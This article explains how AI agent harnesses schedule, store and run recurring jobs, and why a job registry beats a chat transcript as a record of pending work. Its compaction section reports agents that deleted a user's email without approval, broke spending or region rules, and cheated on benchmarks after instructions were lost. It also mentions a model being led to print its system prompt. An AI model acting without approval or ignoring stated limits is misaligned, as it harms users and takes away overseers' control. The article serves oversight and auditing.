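# Scheduled and recurring actions by AI agents: how to record, show and stop them

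## What happens when an agent schedules work for later

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that gives it tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents can also schedule work for later. During a conversation, the agent stores an instruction with a time attached, and a program carries it out at that time, once or repeatedly, usually with nobody watching. The stored instruction is called a job. Server administrators have scheduled commands similarly for decades with cron, the standard Unix scheduler. With agents, a language model can create the job, and the job can start the model again.

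Well-documented examples in 2026 include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's assistant and coding agent; OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people talk to through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp; and Hermes Agent, a similar assistant from Nous Research. Their makers often change the scheduling features, so the descriptions below cover Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent as they worked in late November 2026, and give a date for any older behaviour.

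### Why a model needs something to wake it

The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness provides file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that links one action to the next.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works through a user's request. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a closing message, and control returns to the user. Everything from the user's input to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

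A session, which Codex calls a thread, is a continuing conversation made up of such turns. Its transcript is the stored record of the messages and tool calls. Each time the user writes again, Codex includes the conversation history in the new prompt, so earlier turns reach the model only as text that the harness sends again. That text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older material with a shorter substitute, which is called compaction.

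Between turns, the model does nothing. If it writes "I'll check again at 02:00" but calls no tool, nothing in the loop will act on that sentence. A separate program, the scheduler, has to store the time and start a new turn when that time arrives. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model". The Gateway is OpenClaw's long-running server program, and if it stops, no scheduled jobs run.

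### An invented example

Suppose a developer asks an agent in chat to check the dependencies of a repository called `storefront` at 02:00 each night, and to open a pull request if any need updating. Dependencies are the outside software packages that the code relies on, and a pull request is a proposed change that a colleague can review before it enters the code. The agent creates a job that holds a prompt with these instructions. It also schedules a second job, which runs a script called `backup.sh` at 01:30 to copy the repository before the check begins. The developer then goes home, and the harness keeps running on an office server.

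### The five stages of a job

Both jobs pass through creation, storage, dispatch, run and delivery, and each stage offers something different to write down.

To schedule work, the agent calls a scheduling tool or a person types a command. Claude Code's tool is CronCreate, and the-gigi's *Claude Code Deep Dive* lists its three parameters as of March 2026: a schedule, a prompt, and a setting for whether the job recurs. The conversation contains much more, including who asked and in what words. The stored prompt may not preserve that wording. Just after OpenAI introduced scheduling in ChatGPT, Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, got the model to print its instructions for the feature. They directed it to store a summary of the user's request, written as if the user had sent it, and to guess the time if the user gave none. A model's printout of its own instructions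 is weaker evidence than a published specification, but it suggests that the prompt that later runs can be the model's paraphrase. A careful record therefore keeps the original request, the requester and the session with the stored prompt.

OpenClaw takes a different approach to narrowing the same gap. When its agent offers to turn a repeated request into a job, OpenClaw has it restate the schedule and the task in plain words and wait for the user to confirm. After creating the job, the agent immediately runs it once as a visible test.

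Storage keeps the job after the turn ends. A job registry is a store, outside any conversation, that lists every job and its current state. Hermes Agent keeps its jobs in `jobs.json`, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, while OpenClaw uses a database that also holds the run history. For the dependency check, the entry would contain an identifier, the prompt, the schedule, the next due time, the destination for the result, and whether the job is active or paused.

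Dispatch is when the scheduler hands over a due job to be run. The Hermes scheduler compares each job's next due time with the clock every 60 seconds. The session scheduler in Anthropic's Claude Code checks every second, but a due prompt waits until the current turn ends. Dispatch is easy to leave out of the records because nothing visible has happened yet. Hermes writes a row to a run ledger, its record of attempted runs, before it contacts a model provider. The row starts as claimed, moves to running, and ends as completed, failed or unknown. If the harness wrote to its log only at the end of a run and the server crashed at five seconds past two, the log would be blank for that night, just as it would be if the job had never come due.

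The run is the execution itself. For the dependency check, Hermes would open a fresh session, supply the stored prompt and run the loop until the agent writes a closing message. Nous Research warns that such a session has no memory of the chat where the user set up the job, so the prompt must contain everything the agent needs. If the developer had said ten minutes earlier to leave the payment library alone, and the agent did not copy that into the prompt, the run at 02:00 would go ahead without that instruction. The run leaves its own transcript, while the backup script leaves an exit code (the number with which a program reports success or failure) and whatever it printed. The ledger should also record which model was used, since a Hermes job with no model of its own uses whichever one the user's settings select when it fires.

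Delivery sends the result to a person or another system, and it can fail even when the run succeeds. Hermes records this as a separate status, `delivery_failed`, and stores the reason. In the example, the agent opens the pull request during the run, and delivery covers only the message telling the developer about it. The pull request may therefore exist even if the developer hears nothing on Tuesday morning. The lack of a message can also be intentional. A Hermes prompt may include an instruction to answer with an agreed marker when there is nothing to report, in which case the harness saves the output and sends no message.

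### What a reader can know before the job runs

A job's payload is what the job does when it fires. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists four kinds. For someone checking a job in advance, the main distinction is between a prompt, which starts a model turn, and a shell command, which starts a process without calling a model.

A prompt sets the goal without specifying every action the agent will take. On Monday the dependency check may find nothing. On Tuesday it may find a package with a security flaw and raise the version number, after which the tests fail. The model must then choose whether to rewrite the tests, try another version or stop, and the prompt that the developer approved doesn't cover that choice. The model also has nobody to ask. OpenClaw treats isolated scheduled turns as unattended and requires the final reply to be the finished work, with no request for input. The model's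 input also changes from night to night. It can include new release notes, new code and, if the user turns on a continuity option in Hermes, the output of the job's previous run.

Someone who reads such a job before it runs can therefore judge its purpose and limits, but cannot list the actions it will take. OpenClaw stores an explicit tool policy with each new job that can use tools, and it caps a job that an agent creates at the tools available in the creating turn. Reviewers should read these limits more closely than the prompt, because they can learn more from them about the most harm the job could do. Some prompts are very open. Anthropic's built-in maintenance prompt for Claude Code's `/loop` command directs the model to continue unfinished work, then tend the current pull request, then look for bugs or simplify code if nothing else is pending. It permits irreversible actions only where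 they continue something that the transcript already authorised.

A shell command is easier to review, because the same text gives the machine the same instructions every night. The developer can open `backup.sh` and see which folder it copies and where. The result still depends on the state of the machine, and because the job's entry only names the file, somebody may change the script after the review without changing the entry.

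A command can also hide a model turn. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* gives a cron entry that runs `nightly-health-check.sh` at 03:00. The entry looks like routine maintenance, but the script starts Codex with a prompt to look for vulnerable dependencies and automatically fix any critical ones. A reviewer has to trace the programs a command starts before relying on it to do the same thing each time.

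An agent can also schedule a job that runs without a model. Asked for an alert when memory runs low, Hermes can write a small checking script and schedule it in what Nous Research calls no-agent mode. The model is used only once, to write the script, and a person can read the script before it first runs. When a fixed procedure is enough, this kind of job is easier to check.

### One-shot, interval and cron schedules

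A one-shot job runs once, at a set time such as 16:00 on 1 February or twenty minutes from now. Claude Code then deletes it. An interval job repeats after a fixed duration, such as every 24 hours. A cron job repeats according to the clock and calendar, on a schedule written as five fields. An asterisk in a field means "any".

| Expression | Minute | Hour | Day of month | Month | Day of week | When it fires |
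|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0 2 * * *` | 0 | 2 | any | any | any | 02:00 every day |
| `0 9 15 * 1` | 0 | 9 | 15 | any | Monday | 09:00 on every 15th and on every Monday |

The first is the schedule of the dependency check. A field can also hold a list (`1,15`), a range (`1-5`, which in the last field means Monday to Friday) or a step (`*/15`, which in the first field means every fifteen minutes). People who want a job to run on the 15th only when it falls on a Monday may write the second expression by mistake. If both day fields contain a restriction, the job runs on any date that satisfies either one. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, this job therefore runs five or six times a month instead of once at most. Claude Code follows the same rule. This is a good reason to describe a schedule in a sentence when asking people to approve it.

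When the clocks change, a Hermes cron job set for 02:00 follows local time in its time zone, while a job on a 24-hour interval shifts an hour earlier or later by local time. Claude Code's `/loop` blurs this distinction because it converts a requested interval into a cron expression. Some intervals, such as seven or ninety minutes, don't fit a cron expression neatly, so Claude rounds to the nearest one that does and reports its choice.

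The five fields don't include a time zone. Claude Code reads them in its machine's local time zone and Hermes in the time zone of the user's profile, unless the job specifies another. OpenClaw uses the server's time zone for cron expressions but UTC for one-shot times that lack a zone. If the developer lives in Berlin and the office server is set to UTC, OpenClaw would start a 02:00 check at 03:00 Berlin time in winter and 04:00 in summer.

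Even when the time zone is right, a task may start late by design. Anthropic delays most recurring tasks in a Claude Code session by up to half the time between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes, so that many users' tasks don't call its servers at the same moment. A nightly task set for 02:00 could start at 02:30 every night with nothing wrong.

### How scheduling reached mainstream agents

OpenAI introduced scheduled jobs, called Tasks, for paying ChatGPT users in the week of 14 January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT’s autonomous capabilities expand with scheduled tasks and reminders* (2025) reported a beta release for Plus, Team and Pro subscribers. *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) described modest uses, such as a daily reminder to practise the guitar and a summary of financial news at market close.

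In early 2026, coding agents also began running scheduled jobs, which could change files. Vaughan dates the Codex app to 2 February on the Mac and 4 March on Windows. Its Automations feature can work in a separate copy of a repository and leave the results in an inbox for review. By 23 April, according to OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), some Codex automations could continue an existing conversation with its context, though local runs worked best with the laptop awake and Codex running.

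Claude Code's scheduled tasks were at first deliberately short-lived. When the-gigi described the scheduler in March 2026, closing the session erased every task, and recurring tasks expired after three days. By 24 November, Anthropic had extended the expiry to seven days, and Claude Code restored most unexpired tasks when a user resumed a session. Anthropic also offered cloud tasks that didn't need the user's own machine. OpenClaw's heartbeat is a periodic turn that wakes the agent to check whether anything needs doing. Version 2026.8.1 of OpenClaw moved recurring tasks out of the heartbeat's notes and made them ordinary jobs. By 22 November, OpenClaw's *Automations* used that name for all of these jobs, with `cron` kept as an alias for the command.

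## Why a conversation transcript is a poor record of pending work

Tonight's run of the `storefront` check depends on what the scheduler has stored, while the chat in which the developer set it up is a history of messages and tool calls. Rereading the chat may be enough to find out what the agent still has to do if the task is a reminder due later the same afternoon. But the transcript and the scheduler's store can differ in several ways.

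### A promise and a job can look the same

Suppose the agent ended Monday's conversation with "Done, I'll check the dependencies every night at 02:00." That is true only if the agent also called the scheduling tool and the call succeeded. The messages alone don't show this, but a reader with the full transcript can check the tool call and its result to find out whether the job existed on Monday.

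The conversation in which a job was created may not show whether the job still exists or has changed, because later changes can happen elsewhere. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the release notes for that version's scheduling features, users can edit, pause or remove a job from a web control panel, and OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs.

A harness adds to a transcript but rarely corrects it, so a reader who wants to know a job's current state has to find where it was created and every later change. Research on agents' memory stores suggests that models also handle this badly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which stores that only added entries performed worse than having no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up. The tests concerned memory stores, not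 transcripts, but a transcript also keeps entries that later ones contradict.

### Finding out what is due tonight

An operator who wants to know what will run tonight needs one list that covers every session. With only transcripts, the operator would have to search all of them, including those from sessions that ended weeks ago. The same job may appear as "nightly" or "at two in the morning" in a user's message and as `0 2 * * *` in the tool call. The search would also return promises that never became jobs and jobs that somebody has since cancelled. The operator would then have to work out when each remaining job is next due, allowing for time zones and expiry dates.

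Some jobs are not created in a conversation, so searching through chats would not find them. OpenClaw users can create a job directly in the control panel, and since v2026.8.1 installed packages can also own scheduled jobs.

A job registry stores each job's next due time as a field, so an operator can find upcoming jobs by filtering and sorting on it. Listing them correctly still takes some care. OpenClaw had to change its job listing so that every entry came from a single consistent snapshot, because otherwise a job that changed while the program was fetching the second page could appear twice or not at all.

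### What compaction removes

Compaction can lose a developer's instructions both before and after a scheduled job is created. If the developer puts the payment library off limits early in a long session, and the harness compacts the conversation before the agent writes the job's prompt, the agent may no longer have that instruction to copy. Later compactions can affect jobs that wake an existing session, as Claude Code's session tasks and some Codex automations do. The scheduler supplies the stored prompt in full on each run, but a limit the developer gave only in conversation may be lost if the latest summary omits it. Each run also adds text to the session, which brings the next compaction closer.

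Three studies from 2026 measured how often compaction loses such instructions. All three tested ordinary sessions, so their figures don't give a failure rate for nightly jobs.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on a reported case in which an agent deleted a user's email. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest messages for deletion, and told it to wait for their approval before acting. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions afterwards.

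The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of those 100 sessions. The agent violated it in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost it (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13, the agent made deletions even though it had just received the instruction again.

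The same team then placed 15 different instructions at the start of long conversations assembled from ordinary chats, research sessions and recorded work by Hermes Agent. On average, the compacted versions kept 17% of the instructions, though retention with GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. With 126 instructions that people had written in GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. Most of the summarising models were small or open-weight. Retention was much higher in shorter conversations, reaching about 90% on the Hermes Agent material at 10,000 tokens.

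*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after the harness compacts their session into a summary. Agents built on seven models each received a rule, did other work until the session was compacted, and then received a request that would break the rule. A program checked the resulting tool call, so the main result didn't depend on grading by another model. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall and ranged from 0% to 59% across models. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule.

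In Chen's breakdown by type of rule, violations rose by 50 percentage points for organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a permitted server region, but by 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. This matters for scheduled jobs because an instruction to leave the payment library alone is organisation-specific, and no model would follow it by default. In a smaller test with three models, violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message and 45 for rules in a memory entry, but did not rise for rules in the system message (standing instructions that many harnesses preserve during compaction).

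In this single-author preprint, Chen deliberately made the harness write very short summaries. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%, so the headline figure is probably too high for a harness that writes long summaries.

The results are milder, but still worrying, with stronger models and more realistic work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to rebuild existing command-line programs without access to their source code. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so lost rules did not return. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51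 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The cheating began before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that losing the rules caused it.

The team also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Most limits on a scheduled job are of the last two kinds.

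Task scores, however, barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference. Salle and colleagues explain that after compaction an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files on disk, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. The same reasoning supports keeping jobs in a registry, where the harness can reread them after any number of compactions.

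Models may follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, even without compaction. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that models keep to prohibitions less well as a conversation grows. In Chen's own check, one model obeyed its rule throughout an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to show much about a session that runs for days.

There is some disagreement about the cause. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* attributes the loss to rewriting the context rather than shortening it. Part of its evidence is a finding by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) that agents solved as many coding tasks when old tool outputs were replaced with placeholders as they did with summarising. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt in view, so neither could have lost its rules. And when Wang and colleagues kept only the five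 most recent turns, which shortens a conversation without rewriting it, almost every instruction placed at the start disappeared.

The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, and retention rose above 90% in all three settings. Chen restored the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations in the main test fell to zero, but simple versions of this method failed under some conditions in harder tests. A job record can preserve a job's limits in the same way, as long as the harness supplies them to every run.

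### Resumed, copied and deleted sessions

Claude Code used to erase a session's scheduled jobs when the session closed, but it now restores most of them when the session resumes. The same transcript can therefore come from a session whose job is still live or from one with no job left. To tell whether the job survived, a reader would need to know which version of Claude Code was running.

When a session is copied, both copies contain the messages that set up the job. A harness that rebuilt its jobs from the transcript would create a second `storefront` check, and two agents might open competing pull requests at 02:00. A harness that ties each job to the original session's identifier would avoid this, but the copy would then include a confirmation for a job it doesn't have. Rewinding a conversation to an earlier point can leave a job active with no mention of it in the remaining text. Which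 of these happens depends on how the harness was built, and a reader can't determine that from the transcript.

Restarts cause trouble even for a scheduler with a proper store. OpenClaw's v2026.8.1 fixed bugs in which queued jobs vanished when the Gateway restarted and completed jobs ran a second time. OpenClaw now checks whether an attempt has a saved final result and doesn't rerun it if it does. The conversation where the user requested the job is a poor place to make that check, because a job that runs in a fresh session writes its messages to a different transcript.

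A chat and its scheduled job are separate entries, so deleting one removes the other only if a developer programmed it that way. For instance, one of OpenClaw's August fixes preserves jobs' run history even when the user has set session retention to zero.

A user who deletes a chat to cancel a job may leave the job running, and a user who is only tidying up may cancel a job they wanted. If the job survives, deleting the chat may have destroyed the only explanation of why it exists. This is one way a job becomes orphaned, meaning that it keeps running after its owner or purpose is gone. Users can check the job list, ideally before deleting the chat.

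### Asking the model what it has scheduled

If a user asks an agent which jobs are pending and the model answers without calling a tool, it relies on the text in its context, which may be a summary, and has no access to changes that somebody made in a control panel. The answer may be accurate, but it can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

In one session of the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the user had asked for suggestions, but after compaction the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. If someone had then asked the agent what its task was, it would probably have repeated the summary's version without indicating that the user had asked for something else.

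Notes in the agent's long-term memory have a related weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which such notes were condensed. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the process kept a claim but dropped the source's restrictions on using it. For example, a note that the developer had approved nightly dependency updates might lose its exception for the payment library.

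The answer improves considerably if the model first calls the scheduler's listing tool, because the current entries are then in its context. It can still skip an entry or get a time wrong when it paraphrases a long list, so people should see the scheduler's own output for anything important.

### OpenClaw's inferred commitments

For a few months in 2026, OpenClaw tried to find pending work in the conversation itself. The feature, called inferred commitments, arrived in version 2026.4.29, which changelogs.info's *OpenClaw Changelog Guide* (2026) dates to 29 April. A commitment was a follow-up that nobody had explicitly requested. If a user mentioned an interview the next day, the agent might check in afterwards. According to OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments*, the feature could also detect the agent's own statements that it would follow up once something changed, so it covered some of the promises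 that would otherwise have led to no action. An exact request such as "Remind me at 3 PM" still went to the scheduler.

After the agent replied, OpenClaw could start a hidden extra pass by a language model, in a separate context. This pass read the recent exchange and looked only for follow-ups. It wrote nothing into the visible conversation, and the main agent took no part in it. When the pass found a candidate with high confidence, OpenClaw stored these details:

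- the agent's identifier and the session key
- the original channel and delivery target
- a window of time in which the follow-up was due
- a short suggested message
- metadata to help the heartbeat turn decide whether to send it

Each entry also had a status, such as pending, snoozed or expired. OpenClaw sorted entries into event check-ins, deadline checks, care check-ins and open loops.

When a commitment fell due, OpenClaw added it to a heartbeat turn for the same agent and channel. The model then either sent one message or dismissed the commitment.

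OpenClaw kept the feature off by default. A user who turned it on would receive at most three follow-ups per agent session in any rolling day, unless they changed the limit. Each follow-up could arrive only in the channel where it began, and at least one heartbeat interval after it was created. The turn that delivered it ran without OpenClaw's tools and received the suggested message and metadata, but not the original conversation. By July the documentation also described a warning in the prompt that the metadata was untrusted and that the model must not follow instructions in it. The June version did not mention this warning. Users could list the stored entries with the command `openclaw commitments` and dismiss any they didn't want.

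Because no tools were available at delivery, a mistaken inference would normally have led, at worst, to an unwanted message. The safeguards did less to make pending actions visible. Someone rereading the chat would find the remark about the interview but no sign that OpenClaw had turned it into a pending action. They would have to know about the command to discover that action. The documented fields don't include the sentence that prompted the inference, although the session key would narrow the search for it.

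OpenClaw removed the feature in v2026.8.1. In August, the documentation still included the listing command so that users could review and discard leftover entries. By November the command was gone too, and the database upgrade deleted the old entries and their table. OpenClaw's *Automation* directs anyone who wants a reminder or scheduled work to create an explicit automation with their own schedule and instructions, and adds that automations don't bring back inferred follow-ups. It gives no reason for the removal, and neither do OpenClaw's scheduling notes for the release, which list repairs to the feature. Privacy, cost and annoyed users are possible reasons, but any of them would be a guess. Although the feature looked for pending work in conversations, it still needed a separate store with due times and statuses before it could deliver anything.

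### Why the job record should link to the transcript

A job record on its own would lose information that the transcript keeps, such as the request in the user's own words, the discussion around it and often the reasons, all recorded at the time. Suppose the developer wrote, "Leave the payment library alone until finance finishes its audit on the 20th." The job's prompt might contain only an instruction to exclude the payment library. Someone reading that prompt on the 21st would need the conversation to learn that the exclusion can end. A structured record only has fields for what its designer foresaw, and people give agents reasons and exceptions that no designer would have thought of.

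The transcript also shows the user's request alongside the tool call that created the job, so an investigator can check whether the agent scheduled what the user asked for. From the job record alone, the investigator may not be able to tell whether the job's prompt is faithful to the request or a careless paraphrase.

Claude Code and OpenClaw both use the conversation to help the model decide what to do once a job is running, but the scheduler decides when the job is due. Claude Code's maintenance prompt makes irreversible actions depend on what was authorised in the transcript. In OpenClaw, an owner can turn the current conversation into a recurring job. Each run starts fresh but checks a small amount of recent context from that chat.

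A harness could save every transcript in full, so that compaction shortens only what the model receives. The complete file would help a human investigator, but it wouldn't contain a job that somebody created in a control panel, or give anyone a list of what is due tonight. Salle and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which the harness wrote the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The team didn't measure whether the file helped agents keep to their rules, so it may still have some value for that.

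The job record should therefore link to the transcript and leave it in place. The scheduler acts on the record, so the record has to hold the current schedule, status and limits. The link should lead to the message that prompted the job, since a session can run to hundreds of turns, and the record should include a copy of that message in case the user deletes the chat. If the record and the transcript disagree, a person who notices has to correct the job itself. A correction typed into the chat changes the next run only if the agent also updates the job.

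## Choosing where the job is kept and which session it wakes

Where a scheduler keeps its jobs affects whether the `storefront` check runs after a reboot, who can look it up, and how it is likely to fail. Whoever sets up the job also chooses whether each run starts a new session or continues an existing one. Products differ on both points, and some offer several options.

### Inside a running session

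Claude Code's session tasks fire only while the program is open and idle. If the developer schedules the check as a session task and closes the terminal at 18:00, the check doesn't run at 02:00. Resuming the session at 09:00 restores the task, but Claude Code doesn't make up the missed run, so the next one is due the following night. A reminder set for 20:00 the previous evening would be lost, because Claude Code doesn't restore one-shot tasks whose time has passed.

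Resuming a session also doesn't restore a `/loop` that lets Claude choose the delay before each repetition, from a minute to an hour; the user has to restart it. Background shell commands stay stopped too, so a restored task could keep checking on a build that is no longer running.

Moving the session to the background keeps `/loop` tasks running without a terminal. But if the background process crashes and a self-paced loop comes due before the process restarts, the loop ends. Claude Code puts a notice in the transcript, but the developer sees it only by opening that session.

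A user normally sees a session's tasks by asking Claude, which calls a listing tool. Recent versions print each task's next run time below the call. A colleague who can't open the session can't see this output.

When Claude Code runs without fetching feature flags (settings Anthropic can switch remotely), it saves tasks the user wants to keep across sessions to `.claude/scheduled_tasks.json` in the project folder. Anyone with access to the folder can read that file. But each task runs only in the folder where the user created it. If someone copies the file into a second working copy of the repository, sessions there list the tasks but never run them.

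Keeping a job in the session suits work that matters only while the session is open, such as watching a deployment. For schedules that must outlive the session, Anthropic points users to cloud tasks, GitHub Actions, or Desktop tasks, which can use local files and tools.

### In a file or database on the user's machine

A job saved on disk survives a reboot, but it runs only if the scheduler also restarts. Hermes Agent, as described in Nous Research's *Cron Internals* as of 1 November, keeps all the jobs of one profile (a separate setup with its own settings) in a single file. Anyone with access to the file can open it in a text editor and read each job's prompt, schedule and next due time. To save a change, Hermes writes a temporary file and renames it over the old one, so a crash can't leave the file half-written. A lock prevents two scheduler processes from starting the same batch of due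 jobs.

Hermes normally runs its scheduler in a long-running gateway. For someone who uses just the command-line version, scheduled jobs run only during an active session or when they type a `hermes cron` command.

After an outage, Hermes allows each recurring job a grace period of half its interval, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. The nightly dependency check therefore gets two hours. If the office server comes back at 03:30, Hermes runs the check and marks it as late. If the server comes back at 07:00, Hermes still runs the check once by default and marks it as a catch-up, although an operator can tell Hermes to skip such runs. A week-long outage also leads to only one run. One-shot jobs get only two minutes, after which Hermes retires them and records why, so an outage that delays the dependency check could lose a reminder altogether.

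Jobs can also fail when the file is intact. The scheduler may read different credentials than the developer's terminal does, for example when the gateway runs as a system service, so a prompt that works by hand fails when the scheduler runs it. Nous Research's error message includes the folder the scheduler read, which makes this easier to diagnose. After an update, a gateway still running old code can hand every scheduling check to a newer process and start no jobs itself, while still signalling that it is alive. An operator who only checks that the process is up would miss this, but `hermes cron status` reports it.

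OpenClaw also began with a JSON file. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, in April 2026 the Gateway loaded `jobs.json` into memory and wrote it back whenever a job changed. This could overwrite manual edits made in the meantime, so OpenClaw advised people to edit the file only while the Gateway was stopped.

By 25 June, OpenClaw had moved the jobs, their current state and their run history into SQLite, a database engine that keeps a whole database in one file. After upgrading, an operator runs a repair tool, `openclaw doctor --fix`, which imports the old JSON files and adds `.migrated` to their names. Editing those files no longer changes any job, and the new names make it less likely that an operator will disable the `storefront` check there and expect it to stop.

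A database is harder to read in a text editor, but `openclaw automations list` shows the jobs without using a model. Operators should compare that list before and after an upgrade. During the June migration, OpenClaw skipped malformed entries and copied them to a quarantine file, so a job could drop out of the schedule while its definition still existed. Downgrading can also remove jobs from the schedule, because older versions quarantine jobs that use a newer access setting. OpenClaw recommends recovering them by reinstalling a version that supports the setting.

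OpenClaw stores scheduled jobs separately from conversations. Its *Database layout* describes one file for shared state, which includes the jobs, and a separate file for each agent's sessions and transcripts. A backup of only an agent's own database would therefore include its chats but not its schedule.

OpenClaw catches up on missed recurring jobs by default. The `cron.skipMissedJobs` setting moves them to their next future time instead, which avoids stale reminders and unnecessary model calls but drops the missed work. When the Gateway starts, it postpones overdue jobs that need a model so that they don't run during startup.

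### In a provider's cloud

ChatGPT users can create tasks in a browser. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes the tasks as running in the background and gives no instruction to keep a device on, so they evidently run on OpenAI's servers. A power cut at the developer's office would not stop a task in the cloud. OpenAI also mentions some tasks that run only on the user's computer.

The user can read the tasks on a page called Scheduled, without asking the model. OpenAI also includes them in its Compliance API for enterprise customers but leaves them out of personal data exports, so users who want their own copy of a task's instructions have to make one.

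Cloud tasks often fail by pausing. ChatGPT may pause a task if it is inactive, if somebody archived or deleted its chat, or if an action needs approval. The dependency check could pause for approval because opening a pull request changes data outside ChatGPT. If the developer's settings require approval for that, the task will wait until someone reviews it in the morning. A task created in a ChatGPT project also can't read the files stored there, and OpenAI limits active tasks to between three and fifteen on the plans it lists.

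As of 26 May, Codex's project automations still worked only while the app was running on the user's computer and the project was on its disk. A developer who moved the nightly check from ChatGPT to Codex might therefore find that it stopped whenever they shut down their laptop.

Hermes can divide the work between a cloud service and the user's gateway through Chronos, a managed trigger for hosted gateways. The gateway keeps the job record, and Nous Research's servers hold one alarm per job, set for its next due time. The gateway can shut down between runs, which saves the cost of keeping it on. When an alarm goes off, Nous's service calls the gateway. The gateway checks the caller's token, claims the job so that no other copy of the gateway runs it, and sets the next alarm afterwards.

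This adds a network connection and a login that can fail. If Chronos is misconfigured, Hermes falls back to its built-in scheduler and logs a warning. But that scheduler needs a running process, so it can't wake a gateway that has already shut down.

### In an outside scheduler

A team can also keep the schedule outside the agent's harness. System cron can start an agent from the command line, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start one from a workflow file in the repository. Both schedules survive a harness restart. An administrator can read the cron entries on the server, while anyone who can read the repository can see the workflow file and its history, including who changed it.

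The harness, however, has no record of these schedules, so a check that system cron starts will be missing when the developer asks the agent for its jobs or opens OpenClaw's job list. The outside scheduler can start a command and read its exit code, but it can't detect that an agent has spent an hour retrying the same failed test.

OpenClaw therefore recommends a hard time limit for agents started in this way. Its example, `timeout -k 60 600 openclaw agent ...`, signals the agent to stop after 600 seconds and kills the process if it is still running 60 seconds later. If the outside scheduler retries with the same run identifier while the first run is still active, OpenClaw reports the duplicate and doesn't start a second run. This protection doesn't work if the scheduler generates a new identifier for each retry.

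Splitting related jobs between schedulers can mean that, after an outage, one job runs without the other. Suppose the developer leaves `backup.sh` in system cron at 01:30 and the dependency check in Hermes at 02:00, and the server is down from 01:00 to 03:00. Standard cron doesn't run jobs it missed while the machine was off, so it skips the backup. Hermes runs the check an hour late, which is within its grace period, so the agent changes code on a night with no backup.

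Putting both jobs in Hermes would give them the same rules for missed runs, but both would be overdue at 03:00 and the backup might not finish first. The half-hour gap in the schedule never made the other job wait for the backup. Hermes can run a Python script before the agent's turn and add its output to the prompt, so the developer could use one to check for a backup from that night and instruct the agent to stop if there is none.

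### A fresh session or an existing conversation

A fresh session gives each run its own transcript, so an investigator can read Tuesday's dependency check without separating it from Monday's run or the developer's unrelated questions. The run is also easier to repeat, because the stored prompt should contain everything specific to the job.

A fresh run still gives the model more than the prompt. Hermes loads its persistent memory files, `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md`, into every run. If the developer once told the agent to prefer the newest major version of every package, and Hermes saved that, the preference could affect the nightly check even though it appears in neither the job nor the chat where the developer set up the job. OpenClaw normally adds workspace files to a fresh run, but its `--light-context` option leaves them out. OpenClaw also carries over some settings, such as the user's chosen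 model.

Anyone who wants to reproduce a run therefore needs the versions of these files from that night. The model matters too, and Hermes can pin a job to one. Pinning makes the job's runs easier to compare, but a pinned job doesn't use the user's fallback providers. If the provider is down at 02:00, a pinned job will probably fail, while an unpinned one may run on a different model. For a job that edits code, failing may be better.

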